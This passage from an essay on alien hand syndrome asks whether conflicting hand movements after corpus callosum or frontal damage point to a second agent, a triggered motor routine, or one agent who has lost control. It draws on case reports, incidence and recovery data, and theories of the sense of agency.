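VR's everyday behaviour is better evidence of what her hand was after. It took food while her right hand was using a fork, and it went into the pocket of a doctor's white coat. She complained that she couldn't have anything in front of her. But Moro and colleagues recorded no compulsive use of tools. The hand mostly grabbed things and held them until her right hand removed them. A second agent that wanted those objects for some further purpose would probably have done more with them.

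### Where an object is not enough

The trigger account is harder to reconcile with Alan Parkin's claim that conflict mostly arises when a task offers more than one option or is complex and not fully automatic. Parkin, who with Barry had described a patient with an alien left hand after a burst aneurysm, gave choosing clothes as one example, according to Aboitiz and colleagues. That fits DA's pullover well. If nearby objects were the whole explanation, conflict should depend on what is in reach, and it shouldn't matter whether the patient has a decision to make.

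A second agent would easily explain the pattern, because two agents can disagree only when there is a choice to make. But a choice also activates several actions in a single person. Someone deciding between a green pullover and a blue one considers both, and if her injury prevents her from suppressing the rejected option, her left hand may carry it out. Parkin's claim is therefore good evidence against the simplest trigger account but poor evidence for a second agent.

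The two explanations predict different patterns over repeated choices. If a second agent that prefers green controls the left hand, the hand should take the green pullover most mornings, even when somebody has moved it to another shelf. If the hand takes whichever option the patient rejected, its choice should change with hers, so it should take the blue pullover on days when she has chosen green. DA's doctors didn't record which pullovers her left hand took, so her case fits both explanations.

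Lunardelli and colleagues gave DA a series of one-handed and two-handed tasks meant to provoke a conflict, and none appeared. Her left hand scored 16 out of 16 for miming the use of tools and made no mistakes with real ones. This is puzzling because she was still having trouble with that hand at home.

Lunardelli and colleagues suggest that her surroundings drove the hand more than any goal did. This doesn't fit their results very well, because the hand acted correctly in tests that put familiar objects in front of her. A better explanation is that the examiner's instructions helped prompt the correct action, leaving less for her to start by herself. Nishikawa's patients also had trouble mainly with actions they chose themselves. On this explanation, the hand does the wrong thing when the intended action is only weakly prompted, and a nearby object is only part of the cause.

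The contrast between home and clinic may have simpler explanations. DA's hands usually cooperated well even at home, so a testing session may have been too short to catch a conflict. The descriptions of the doors and the pullovers also came from DA herself, in an interview. These points make the contrast less certain, though neither is a reason to doubt her account.

Some acts are unrelated to what the patient is doing. Mark mentions a man who was shaving with one hand when the other unzipped his jacket. Unzipping a jacket isn't the opposite of shaving, so neither Parkin's account nor a wish to stop the shave explains it. A zip within reach is a plausible trigger. It's also possible that a second agent was too warm, but then the hand should have gone on to take the jacket off. The report gives no clear reason for the act.

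Alien hands also move while patients are asleep. According to Mark, they have groped, slapped and choked their owners, often waking them. A sleeping patient isn't looking at an object or trying to do anything the hand could oppose, but touch could still be a trigger, since the hand is in contact with sheets and skin. Touch could explain the groping. It explains the choking much less well, but nobody has identified a goal that explains the choking either.

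### When the wrong hand obeys

When an examiner orders a movement, the goal is known, which makes it easier to see how the hand responds to it. *A New Sign of Callosal Disconnection Syndrome* (Lavados, Carrasco and colleagues, 2002) describes a woman, EB, who was asked to make gestures such as a military salute or the sign of the cross with a particular hand. Her wrong hand carried out the examiners' orders, and her doctors named the condition agonistic dyspraxia.

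| Hand she was told to use | Other hand responded, September 1997 | Other hand responded, January 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 of 17 orders | 5 of 17 orders |
| Left | 17 of 17 orders | 4 of 17 orders |

In September, when EB was supposed to use her right hand, the left responded after an average of 2.7 seconds. When the right hand did make the gesture, it took 11.2 seconds. EB stared at the hand that was supposed to move, so she hadn't confused left and right. She had no trouble copying gestures, and if the examiner didn't name a hand, she used either one.

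The hand that moved made the right gesture but ignored the instruction about which hand to use. EB plainly understood that instruction, and an agent trying to please the examiner would have followed it. When the examiner held the hand down, or EB sat on it, it kept trying to make the gesture. The hand was persistent in a way, but it repeated the same movement instead of finding a way round the obstacle, and a routine triggered by the order would do the same.

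Another of EB's tests is harder to explain this way. She couldn't name objects by touch when she held them out of sight in either hand. Her free hand tended to reach over and grasp the object too, and when it succeeded, Lavados and colleagues report, she could sometimes name the object. This looks like a change of means, because one hand had failed and the other provided what was missing.

The free hand may have helped only by luck, since grasping an object that the other hand is holding is typical alien hand behaviour. Even if the hand was pursuing a goal, that goal was to name the object, which EB herself was trying to do. Only a goal that the patient doesn't share would point to a second agent.

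Other people's words can influence the hand in less formal settings too. In *Good Prognosis of Mixed Alien Hand Syndrome by Verbal-Cue Rehabilitation Exercise*, a 57-year-old woman's guardian helped with her treatment by telling her how to complete the movement she wanted to make whenever her left hand interfered with her right. The conflicts became less frequent, and they didn't return as the guardian gave fewer cues. After three months they had stopped.

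The cues may well have helped at the time, but it is unclear how much they contributed to her recovery. The swelling in her corpus callosum also went down over the three months, and her doctors accept that some of the improvement may have been spontaneous. Her right hand also stopped grasping compulsively, although the guardian's cues were for conflicts caused by the left. This suggests that something besides the cues helped her recover.

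All three views can explain the effect of a spoken cue. The words could trigger the correct routine, a second agent could understand them and cooperate, or the words could help a single agent regain control. Pacherie favours something like the first explanation for MA. She suggests that patients like him may depend too much on social cues, such as orders, as well as on physical objects. One test would be to replace the words with a tone that the patient has learned to associate with letting go. If the tone worked equally well, the hand's response to the order would be no evidence that a second agent understood it.

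Mark's list of related disorders includes a form of obedience in which patients automatically follow instructions meant for the patient next to them. They understand the instruction and carry it out, but have no reason to. A person can therefore do what someone says with almost no purpose.

### Mark's two readings

Mark wavers between two explanations that differ on whether the hand has goals. In the first, the body contains two independent units that may "combat for control of the body", and these would have goals. In the second, a silent hemisphere merely reacts, and it need not have any. He connects this reflexive explanation with disorders in which the surroundings seem to take over a patient's actions, including utilization behaviour.

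The two readings are not strictly contradictory, since a hemisphere could be capable of planning and still act on impulse most of the time, as people do. But the readings predict different behavior from the hand. A hemisphere that plans should sometimes prepare for what it wants, for instance by moving an obstacle before the patient has started to do anything, whereas one that only reacts should always act after something else has happened. In the acts that Mark cites for the reflexive reading, the left hand carries out a request before the right can respond, which is fast but still comes after the request.

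*Hemispheric disparity theory* allows for both triggers and goals. It treats the callosal alien hand as a release from the dominant hemisphere's control that happens at several levels. At the lowest level, patients handle whatever is within reach. Above that, the hand copies or interferes with the other one. At the highest level, the conflict affects whole activities such as walking and dressing. An object could then be enough to explain a grasp, while a patient who dresses and undresses repeatedly may have competing plans. The levels don't show whether those plans belong to one agent or two.

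### The hand that shuts the wardrobe

Suppose a patient like DA opens a wardrobe with her right hand to get dressed, and her left hand pushes it shut. A second agent might want the door closed, or the right hand's pull might trigger a push from the left. Or the patient might be the only agent and be partly reluctant to get dressed, with the injury letting that reluctance affect what her left hand does. Changing the situation would distinguish some of these explanations.

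| Change | Second agent who wants the door shut | Routine triggered by the right hand's pull | One agent who is reluctant to dress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is locked shut and the right hand pulls | No push, because the door is already shut | Left hand pushes anyway | No push, because she can't get at the clothes |
| A wedge holds the door open | Left hand tries something else, such as removing the wedge | Left hand keeps pushing or gives up | She may find another way to avoid dressing |
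| Someone has removed the clothes | Left hand still shuts the door | Left hand still shuts the door | No push, because there is nothing to put on |
| The right hand lets go halfway | Left hand finishes shutting the door | Left hand doesn't start another push | Left hand has no reason to continue if she has given up dressing |

The locked door is the most useful of these tests because the supposed second agent already has what it wants before the hand moves. If the hand still pushed the shut door, the push would be hard to explain as an attempt to shut it. The wedge best tests whether the hand can switch to another way of reaching the same goal. Removing the clothes wouldn't show whether the hand is following a routine or acting for an agent that simply likes closed doors.

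A critic could dispute some of the details these predictions depend on. If the trigger is the sight of an open door, and not the right hand's pull, the left hand should stay still at the locked door and finish shutting the open one when the right hand lets go. It would then behave like the hand of a second agent who wants the door shut, except when the wedge is in place. A second agent who wanted to stop the patient dressing would also behave like a single agent who was reluctant to dress. And the one-agent view doesn't require reluctance. If the patient has only lost control of the hand, that view makes the same predictions as the routine explanation.

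Repeating the changes in a random order would help, because a single push against a locked door could be a mistake. Experimenters could also make a closed door less desirable, for example by playing an unpleasant noise whenever it shut, and then test the patient with the noise off. If the left hand still closed the door as often as before, that would suggest a habit or a trigger.

None of the experiments described above did this. Buxbaum and colleagues, Kritikos and colleagues, and Riddoch varied what was around the hand, but not whether the outcome of its action was still worth having. Moro and colleagues came closest, by using dangerous objects.

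Two cases give limited evidence about what would happen. EB's hand kept attempting the same gesture while someone held it down, as a routine would if it were blocked. *The Role of White Matter Disconnection* describes another patient, BG, whose affected hand moved when her other hand started an action. The other hand's movement is therefore a credible trigger, but the case doesn't show whether BG's affected hand would have stopped if the other one had let go halfway.

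An examiner could run the locked-door test in an afternoon with a patient whose conflicts are frequent. It would be harder with someone like DA, whose left hand never misbehaved when an examiner told her what to do. Someone would have to lock her wardrobe secretly and wait for her to try to open it for her own reasons.

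## Why conflict between the hands is rare and usually fades

Most people with damage to the corpus callosum never develop an alien hand. Conflict between the hands is rare even after such damage, and in many patients it goes away. This is a problem for the view that disconnecting the hemispheres creates a second agent, because two agents sharing a body for life would presumably clash often.

How much this counts against a second agent depends partly on the figures, which are less solid than they look.

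### How often the hands fight

The best figure for strokes comes from a single hospital, where doctors evaluated 157 patients with strokes in the corpus callosum over 11 years. According to Mark, five of them (3%) had an alien hand. The table compiled by Moghib and colleagues lists the symptom of one of these five as a strong grip, so at most four of the 157 had conflict between their hands.

*Post‑stroke disorders of ownership and agency, alien/anarchic hand syndrome* (Cardile, Campana and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published stroke cases, including these five. All five also had damage to the cingulate gyrus, the strip of cortex just above the corpus callosum. When their doctors last assessed them, 4 to 17 days later, two had recovered and three had improved.

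These strokes are a poor test of Schechter's argument because they damaged only part of the corpus callosum in at least some patients. If the other 152 patients still had working connections between the hemispheres, their lack of conflict is no surprise.

*Dr. Strangelove demystified* (Helmstaedter et al., 2021) reviewed the cases of 18 people (15 according to Mark) who had undergone callosotomy for epilepsy. Three of them developed a permanent conflict between the hands, in which the left worked against the right. Surgeons had cut only the front part of the corpus callosum in one of the three.

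All three were naturally left-handed, though two had learned to write with the right hand. Before surgery, doctors had anaesthetised one hemisphere at a time and found that both contributed to language, the left more than the right. Helmstaedter and colleagues think this unusual combination caused the trouble. The surgery disconnected the left hemisphere, which contributed more to language, from the naturally dominant left hand.

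This finding doesn't clearly favour either view. A right hemisphere with a skilled hand and some language of its own is the best candidate for a capable second agent. But the dominant hand also has the most practised routines, so a loss of inhibition should show up there most. The series does suggest that cutting the corpus callosum is not enough by itself to cause conflict between the hands, since 15 of the 18 patients had none.

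How rare the conflict appears also depends on how closely anyone looks for it. Ferguson, Rayport and Corrie found oddities in every split-brain subject they followed, and Mark cites their study as evidence that an alien hand can last for years. A patient whose left hand sometimes puts the wrong thing in a shopping basket may never mention it to a surgeon, so the published figures probably reflect the cases that were bad enough to complain about.

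### How long it lasts

According to Mark, alien hand syndrome usually appears days or weeks after an acute brain injury and goes away in under a year. But it began within minutes of a stroke in one patient and seven years after a stroke in a young child, and another patient recovered within hours.

Recovery also depends on the cause. Fisher's review, *Alien hand phenomena*, describes improvement after most acute injuries to the corpus callosum, but calls the process in corticobasal degeneration irreversible.

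Even for strokes, the evidence of recovery is weaker than Mark's summary suggests. Cardile and colleagues found 42 patients whose reports included a brain scan and a follow-up time. Nine recovered completely within six months. Another 18 still had symptoms at their last examination, but that was also within six months, and for one man it was after two days. Doctors followed the remaining 15 for 6 to 24 months, and only two recovered.

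Thirteen out of 15 is probably too high an estimate of the share of patients who never get better. Doctors have little reason to keep examining someone whose hand has returned to normal, so the patients with long follow-ups are mostly the ones who stayed ill. Nobody knows whether the 18 patients whose reports stop early recovered.

Only seven of the 42 had damage to the corpus callosum alone, and their outcomes were mixed.

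| Patient with damage to the corpus callosum alone | Last assessment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 71 | 2 weeks | Resolved |
| Man, 41 (the construction worker) | 2 months | Resolved |
| Woman, 26 | 3 months | Resolved |
| Woman, 40 (EB, whose wrong hand obeyed orders) | 7 months | Decreased |
| Woman, 58 | 2 months | Persisting |
| Woman, 36 | 3 months | Persisting |
| Man, 37 | 24 months | Persisting |

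The construction worker's entry is misleading, because he was freezing on staircases by the time the conflict between his hands had almost stopped. Mark cites another patient who could not decide between opposing actions after the conflict between the hands had ended. Someone who argues for a second agent could fairly say that the conflict in these patients had only changed form. If so, counting only conflicts between the hands would underestimate how long it lasted.

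Among the patients whose symptoms lasted beyond six months, most had frontal damage as well as damage to the corpus callosum. Cardile and colleagues themselves examined one woman who had both. A month after her stroke, her left hand grasped at objects, opposed her right hand and once tried to strangle her. At 18 months it still grasped at things during meals, but only occasionally. Whether symptoms persist therefore seems to depend on damage to the frontal areas that hold back triggered movements, as the motor-routine view would predict. The second-agent view doesn't obviously predict this, since frontal damage on one side doesn't separate the hemispheres any further.

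### Growing up without a corpus callosum

About one baby in 4,000 is born with part or all of the corpus callosum missing. People born this way almost never have an alien hand, though they might seem to be natural examples of two agents in one body if this bundle of fibres is what makes two hemispheres into one agent.

People born without a corpus callosum apparently have other connections between the hemispheres. *Alien Hand, Restless Brain* cites imaging studies that found unusual tracts joining the hemispheres through the smaller anterior and posterior commissures. Activity in matching regions on the two sides still rises and falls together, which it does not after surgery to cut the corpus callosum. The absence of conflict in these people is therefore weak evidence against the second-agent view, which predicts two agents only where the hemispheres have stopped communicating.

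Mark cites only two exceptions. One patient developed an alien hand while taking carbidopa/levodopa for a tremor, and it went away after the drug was stopped. The other is AM, whose right hand pulled off the trousers that his left was putting on. He had lived for about 45 years without a corpus callosum before the conflicts began, a month after his prolonged seizure. By September 2013, 18 months after the seizure, they happened only very occasionally, and by September 2014 he had had none for six months.

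Ridley and colleagues scanned AM in December 2012, during the period of conflicts, and again in February 2015. He lay with his eyes closed for 15 minutes while they measured how closely activity in 84 brain regions rose and fell together. They expressed this as correlations, where 1 means perfectly in step and 0 means unrelated, and compared his with those of 16 healthy men.

At the first scan, 13 connections were significantly weaker than in the healthy men. Nine ran between the hemispheres and four lay within the right hemisphere. All 13 involved the upper or inner frontal cortex. The correlation between the left and right superior frontal regions was 0.41, compared with an average of 0.91 in the healthy men. The correlation between the right superior frontal region and the left supplementary motor area was 0.27, compared with 0.87. The salience network, a set of regions that helps pick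 out which stimuli matter, also worked less efficiently.

By the second scan, none of the 13 connections was significantly weak and the salience network was back to normal, but a network linking the right frontal and parietal lobes was still abnormal. Ridley and colleagues suggest that AM had regained the ability to disregard movements that his surroundings prompted.

A correlation of 0.41 is far from zero, and four of the weak connections did not cross between the hemispheres. Both facts count against another explanation that a defender of the second agent could offer, that AM's hemispheres separated after the seizure and later rejoined. AM had no scan of this kind before the seizure, so it is unclear whether the connections weakened when the conflict began, and this affects both explanations.

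AM may not have recovered fully, either. Tilsley, Romaiguère and colleagues tested his reaching in 2018 for *Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum* (2021). Their table of clinical features lists weekly episodes of alien hand, though it isn't clear when these occurred. They write that he improved significantly, but don't say that he recovered fully.

### How much connection is enough

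Surgical cases show more clearly what separates the hemispheres. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander et al., 2025) reports brain scans of a new group of adults who had undergone callosotomy. Mark cites it as evidence that the hemispheres can work independently after the corpus callosum is completely cut. But in one patient who had kept only a small part of the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum, the networks that span the two hemispheres were intact.

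His surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped with about a centimetre of fibres left because an artery in the area became congested, according to the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). Lukas Volz, a neurologist at the University of Cologne who worked on the study, had expected partial surgery to disrupt whichever networks relied on the severed fibres, but it did not.

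The man's behaviour matched his scan. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No Disconnection Syndrome after Near-Complete Callosotomy*, compared him with three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. Those three had the usual difficulties on tasks that gave information to one hemisphere and required a response from the other, but he did as well as someone with an intact corpus callosum.

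One patient's case gives good reason to doubt that a stroke in part of the corpus callosum leaves two separate agents when some of the rear fibres survive, though it can't establish how many fibres everyone needs.

Tilsley and colleagues tested two patients who kept the whole splenium and still had conflict between their hands. MS, a 50-year-old woman, had lost the middle of her corpus callosum when an aneurysm burst. When she opened the wardrobe with one hand to choose clothes, the other hand would shut it. MM, a 29-year-old man, had lost all of his corpus callosum except the splenium, and his left hand tried daily to shut doors that his right hand was opening.

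So MM had more of his splenium left than the surgical patient, yet had far more trouble. Perhaps he had not had enough time to adapt, since his stroke had happened only five months earlier. He and MS also had some signs of disconnection, such as difficulty passing information about the position of one arm to the other. But his stroke had damaged the cingulate gyrus as well as the corpus callosum, and that is a plausible reason for the conflict between his hands.

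Conflict between the hands can occur when the hemispheres are still partly connected, and most people in the callosotomy series didn't develop it, presumably including some whose hemispheres were completely disconnected. The argument for a second agent conflates conflict with disconnection. If conflict does not closely follow disconnection, it is a poor guide to whether disconnection has produced a second agent.

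### Damage that ordinary scans miss

An ordinary brain scan shows where tissue has died, but a stroke can also cut the fibres between regions that look healthy. Researchers estimate this damage by imaging how water moves along the fibres, or by comparing the patient's injury with a map of fibres in healthy people to see which ones it crosses.

In *The Role of White Matter Disconnection in the Symptoms*, Pacella, Ricciardi and colleagues (2021) used both methods on BG, the woman whose affected hand moved when her other hand started an action. Her stroke was towards the back of the right hemisphere, yet she had symptoms more typical of damage at the front, including grasping and conflict between the hands. Imaging showed that the stroke had disrupted long tracts running forward to the frontal lobe, which may explain these symptoms. The conflicts were less frequent by three months but still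 occurred at six.

The woman Cardile and colleagues followed had a similar pattern. Their map suggested that her stroke had cut the frontal aslant tract, which they link to starting voluntary movements, as well as fibres within the frontal and parietal lobes. The map was based on other people's tracts, so this evidence is less direct than the measurements of BG's own tracts.

These findings help to explain why conflict between the hands is so rare. If it usually requires damage to both the corpus callosum and particular tracts or frontal areas, few strokes will cause it, and surgeons who cut only the corpus callosum will usually spare those other tracts and areas. Its rarity would then depend on where injuries fall and would not be evidence of how many agents a damaged brain contains. The explanation is still incomplete, since *Heterogeneity of trans-callosal structural connectivity and effects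 on resting state subnetwork integrity* describes such syndromes as hard to predict after callosotomy.

### Would two agents fight?

Someone who believes there is a second agent can deny that the two would be likely to clash, because they would have good reasons to get along. They would share a stomach and a home, and both would suffer if their body walked into traffic. They would also have the same memories from before the surgery.

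Some evidence suggests that cooperation would be easy. Tilsley and colleagues had MS, MM and AM reach for targets with the dominant arm while wearing goggles that shifted their view 17 degrees to the right. They adapted, and when the goggles came off, some of the adjustment carried over to the other arm, about as much as in healthy people. *Hemispheric disparity theory* adds that both hemispheres get continuous feedback from the same body and surroundings. The hemispheres also share a limited supply of attention, so a demanding task in one can impair performance in the other. A second agent would therefore have few chances to pursue a separate plan.

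This reply is a good defense of the two-agent view, but it makes the lack of lasting conflict almost worthless as evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a split-brain patient is equally likely to contain one agent or two, and that a single agent would show little lasting conflict 95% of the time. If two agents would get along only 20% of the time, seeing little conflict lowers the probability of two agents from 50% to about 17%. If they would get along 90% of the time, the probability falls only to about 49%.

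The same reasoning applies to conflict. On the second set of numbers, lasting conflict would be twice as likely with two agents as with one, so it would still be some evidence for two. But that assumes a single agent would have mostly intact control of movement. In someone with frontal damage, the hands might well conflict just as often with one agent as with two, and then conflict would not be evidence either way. So anyone who explains a lack of conflict by cooperation between two agents can't treat every conflict as a sign of two agents.

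What the hands fight about is more informative than how often they fight. If shared aims explain why conflict is rare, the hands should fight where the two agents' aims differ, but they fight over trousers, wardrobes and doors. AM's hemispheres had cooperated in getting dressed for about 45 years, and it is hard to see why one of them would start to object to putting on trousers. A second agent could have its own reasons, but the defender has already explained the usual lack of conflict by saying that the two agents want the same things.

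### Why the trouble starts late

The delay is also a problem for the second-agent view. Callosotomy separates the hemispheres in one operation, so any second agent should exist as soon as the patient wakes up. We would then expect the worst conflict early on, before the two agents had learned each other's habits, not conflict that first appears after a month.

A patient lying in a hospital bed may do little that could bring the hands into conflict. Weakness could also hide the problem, because a hand that can barely move can't unbutton a shirt, regardless of what controls it. AM's right side was weak for two weeks after his seizure, and Mark notes that when weakness accompanies an alien hand, the weakness usually comes first.

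The motor-routine view needs a similar explanation, because if the injury destroys inhibition at once, the hand should start grabbing things at once. Mark suggests that the brain reorganises slowly and badly after the injury, and that further reorganisation later brings recovery. This might also explain why children rarely develop an alien hand, if a younger brain reorganises differently.

The worked example of a hand and a nearby cup shows how the delay could arise. As before, the numbers are invented, and the hand moves if the total exceeds 0.5.

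| Time since injury | From the sight of the cup | Inhibition | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First days | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Hand stays still |
| One month | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | Hand grasps the cup |
| One year | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | Hand stays still |
| One year, patient exhausted | 0.6 | −0.05 | 0.55 | Hand grasps the cup |

The injury first weakens both the routine and the inhibition. If the routine recovers sooner, the hand makes unwanted movements until the inhibition recovers too. Laplane's patients made few spontaneous movements just after losing a supplementary motor area, which gives this some support. The last row matches what happened to MS. Her conflicts had mostly gone by six months, but when Tilsley and colleagues tested her two years later, they still came back occasionally when she was stressed or tired.

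An account with two adjustable quantities can fit almost any course of illness, so it needs a test. Doctors could measure the strength and speed of the hand every day after a stroke. If weakness hides the problem until movement returns, conflict should begin soon after the hand recovers, and patients who were never weak should have it almost immediately. This would still not explain the child whose symptoms took seven years to appear.

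### What happens to the second agent on recovery

If a second agent caused the conflict, it must have changed when the conflict stopped. It may have merged with the first agent or learned to cooperate with it.

Merging is possible where the hemispheres regain their connection, as they perhaps did in AM, but much less plausible when the connection stays broken. At 18 months, the woman seen by Cardile and colleagues still couldn't name objects by touch with her left hand, although she could with her right. Information from her left hand was apparently still not reaching the hemisphere that speaks, yet the hand had become much less troublesome. Mark describes another patient whose conflict resolved even though its cause was a degenerative disease of the white matter. Two years later the disease had caused memory loss and severe brain shrinkage.

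Learning to cooperate fits these cases better. It also fits MS, since people quarrel more when they are tired. But it doesn't easily explain the patient whose alien hand went away after a course of tablets ended. That patient was born without a corpus callosum, so the change in medication didn't reconnect anything, and it would be a strange coincidence if a second agent became cooperative just then. It would be simpler to suppose that the drug had altered how easily movements start.

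Most stroke patients probably never had a second agent, since they kept some connection between the hemispheres and their symptoms came and went with their control of movement. But in people with a complete callosotomy, the separation on which Schechter bases her argument remains after the conflict between their hands ends. If she is right about them, even the patients with no conflict between their hands have a second agent.

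## What the patient's sense of a foreign will shows

The patient might seem best placed to notice a second agent in her body. In reports that Pacherie collects, patients say that the hand "has a mind of its own", "does what it wants to", or is "always trying to get into the act". If they are right, there is little doubt that their bodies contain a second agent.

A patient can notice that her hand's movement doesn't feel like something she is doing, and perhaps that it seems to have a purpose, but she can't observe who is moving the hand. How much we can infer from this depends on how the brain produces the feeling of acting and how often that feeling is wrong.

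Few patients seem to mean it literally when they say the hand has a will of its own. People with schizophrenia who have delusions of control may say that the CIA, a computer or the examiner is moving their body. Pacherie notes that people with an anarchic hand make no such claims. They attribute a will to the hand itself, much as people do to a car that won't start.

### What patients say when someone asks

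So many case reports don't record whether the patient sensed any outside control that nobody knows how common the feeling is. In *Alien limb in the corticobasal syndrome*, Lewis-Smith, Wolpe and colleagues (2020) asked about it directly. They asked 30 people with corticobasal syndrome, the pattern of symptoms that corticobasal degeneration typically causes, 13 questions about the previous six months. A relative or carer was there to confirm the answers and help the patient remember.

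| Symptom | Patients who reported it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Prefers to hold the hand with the other one | 16 |
| Hand sometimes feels as if it doesn't belong to the patient | 15 |
| Hand floats up on its own | 14 |
| Prefers to keep the hand in a pocket | 6 |
| Hand tries to stop the good hand | 5 |
| Hand feels as if it belongs to somebody else | 5 |
| Someone else seems to be controlling the hand | 5 |

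Of the 30 people, 25 had at least one of the 13 symptoms. Half felt that the hand was not theirs, but only five felt that someone else controlled it. So even among people with a misbehaving hand, the feeling that most suggests a second agent is unusual.

Lewis-Smith and colleagues also questioned 25 people with progressive supranuclear palsy, another degenerative movement disorder. Only one reported anything, a fidgety hand that he tended to hold. This suggests that patients don't say yes just because a doctor asks.

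All 15 patients who felt the hand wasn't theirs also had unwanted movements, and six others had unwanted movements but still felt the hand was theirs. Lewis-Smith and colleagues think patients may lose control of the hand first and come to feel that it is foreign later. If so, the feeling of foreignness is a reaction to the hand's behaviour and not a separate observation of what causes it. But the researchers examined most patients only once, so they couldn't check the order.

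Mark regards this as the first comprehensive questionnaire for identifying people with alien hand. Its main advantage is that everyone answers the same questions, so a "no" is better evidence that something didn't happen than its omission from a case report. But the questionnaire relies on memory, and it records whether something happened, not how often. It also has no question about what the hand seems to want. People with callosal strokes, whose hands are more likely to work against each other, might answer differently.

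### Two accounts of the feeling of acting

On the comparator account, the feeling of acting is a by-product of the way the brain controls movement. When someone reaches for a cup:

1. The brain works out the motor commands that will bring the hand to the cup.
2. It uses a copy of those commands to predict what the movement will feel and look like.
3. The senses supply information about what actually happens.
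4. The brain compares the prediction with the result. If they match, the person feels that she moved her hand. If they don't, the movement seems to come from outside.

Tickling provides some of the evidence. People can't tickle themselves very well, and the sensation gets weaker the more closely the touch matches the time and place they predicted. Patients with delusions of control can tickle themselves, as we would expect if their predictions were faulty. Benjamin Libet's timing experiments also fit this explanation. People reported starting a movement 80 to 200 milliseconds before it began, so the feeling of moving can't depend entirely on sensing the movement.

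On the narrator account, people work out what they have done much as they interpret other people. They claim an act as their own if it fits what they believe, want and intend. In the psychologist Daniel Wegner's version, a person feels that she caused an act if she had a matching thought beforehand, and if she had no such thought, she may invent one afterwards.

People do claim acts they never intended or never performed. Young children who hit a target by luck say they meant to. Some paralysed patients say they are raising an arm that hasn't moved, and make excuses when someone points this out. Split-brain subjects tend to make up reasons for what the right hemisphere has done.

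Pacherie argues against the easy explanation of alien hand that each account seems to offer. One is that the comparator detects a mismatch. The other is that the narrator finds that eating fish bones doesn't fit Mrs GP's idea of what she was doing at dinner.

### Pacherie's argument

She compares alien hand with utilization behaviour. Patients with either condition fail to resist triggers to act, but only those with an alien hand disown the resulting actions. Lhermitte's patient, who had utilization behaviour, put on three pairs of glasses and did not complain about his hands.

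She argues that the comparator can't explain this difference because it seems to be working in both groups. The hand reaches its target, fits its grip to the object and corrects its errors, all of which require commands, predictions and feedback to agree. Both groups should therefore feel that they are acting.

A defender of the comparator could reply that an alien movement comes without a usable prediction, because the injury has disconnected the predicting system from sensory feedback. Biran and colleagues suggested this, according to Wolpe, Hezemans and Rowe. There would then be no match to produce the feeling of acting. But it is hard to see how a hand without usable predictions could be so skilful, unless the brain makes one comparison to steer the hand and another to produce the feeling.

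The narrator has the opposite problem. Neither group's behaviour makes much sense in the light of what the patient wants, so both groups should disown it. Pacherie considers three ways to rescue the account:

- The two groups might have had different habits of explanation before they became ill. But there is no reason why brain damage should sort people by their earlier habits.
- The narrator might be faulty in people with an alien hand. But then it ought to disown what the other hand does as well.
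- The narrator might be faulty in people with utilization behaviour. She finds this more promising, because their excuses are oddly impersonal. They say that it seemed the thing to do, whereas a split-brain subject or someone acting on a hypnotist's suggestion will come up with personal reasons.

The third option combines the two accounts. The comparator produces a minimal feeling of acting in both groups. In alien hand, an intact narrator overrides that feeling because the act doesn't fit, while in utilization behaviour, a damaged narrator fails to override it.

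She still thinks that something is missing. Healthy people, whose narrators work well, also do things that conflict with their intentions, such as putting the keys in the fridge, but they don't usually disown the act. Feinberg and colleagues also described a man whose right hand felt foreign even when it did what he wanted. He complained that it made movements before he intended them, but the movements fitted his plans, so it is hard to explain why a narrator would reject them.

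Pacherie therefore adds a third layer between the other two. She proposes that forming an intention of one's own and putting it into effect has a distinctive feeling of urge or effort. Patients with utilization behaviour have lost the ability to form such intentions, so they have none that could make an act feel unwilled by contrast. Patients with an alien hand still form these intentions but can't carry them out with that hand, and so "they experience their will as powerless".

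On this account, a patient who says that her hand has a will of its own has noticed that her own will isn't controlling it. This explanation fits most of the complaints well, but it fits Feinberg's patient less well, because his hand moved early but not against his wishes.

### Whether the third layer exists

One part of this proposal has good support, namely that an act feels foreign only if the patient's own goals are intact. The same idea appears in theories with no third layer. Wolpe, Hezemans and Rowe use it to explain why people with frontotemporal dementia may grasp and use objects without finding their behaviour alien. In their account, the disease damages the higher levels that hold the person's goals, so no goal conflicts with the movement.

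Some patients with alien movements in both hands also help to rule out a simpler explanation, that the hand feels foreign because the patient has a normal hand to compare it with. Mark lists several reports of such patients. One of them, described by Gasquoine, had lost the medial frontal cortex on both sides. He was among the patients who said that they had not willed what their hands did and found it embarrassing.

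The evidence for a distinctive signal of willing is thinner. Pacherie cites a study by Fried and colleagues, who electrically stimulated the supplementary motor area and found that patients could feel an urge to move without moving. She also cites Haggard and Magno, who asked people to press a key when they heard a sound and then say when they had pressed it. A magnetic pulse over the primary motor cortex delayed the press much more than the person's awareness of it. A pulse over the supplementary motor area delayed awareness more and the press much less.

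Both results suggest that the supplementary motor area contributes to the feeling of acting. Neither shows that a separate signal ties an intention to the movement that carries it out, and Pacherie presents that step as speculation. Alien hand often follows damage to this area, which is also a problem for her argument. If the area supplies the feeling of effort, these patients should feel less effort, but her argument depends on them feeling the effort and failing.

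Another experiment supports her better. *Sense of agency in health and disease* (Moore and Fletcher, 2012) describes how Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. A current in the lower parietal cortex made the patients feel that they intended to move, and a stronger one made them believe they had moved when they hadn't. Strong enough stimulation of the premotor cortex made them move without noticing. The patients couldn't see their bodies, and seeing them might have corrected these mistakes.

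Moore and Fletcher point out that neither standard account predicts this. There was no movement for a comparator to check or a narrator to explain. An intention seems to have been enough to produce the feeling of acting, as we might expect if willing has a feeling of its own.

However, they explain the result without a third layer. They propose that the brain judges whether it caused a movement by combining all the available cues, such as intentions, sensations and prior beliefs, and giving more weight to the reliable ones. A patient with an alien hand sees and feels her hand move, which suggests that she caused the movement, but she can still consult her goals, and they count against this. A patient with utilization behaviour can't consult his goals, so he accepts the movement as his own. This explains the main contrast with fewer parts, so the third layer is best treated as a reasonable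 guess.

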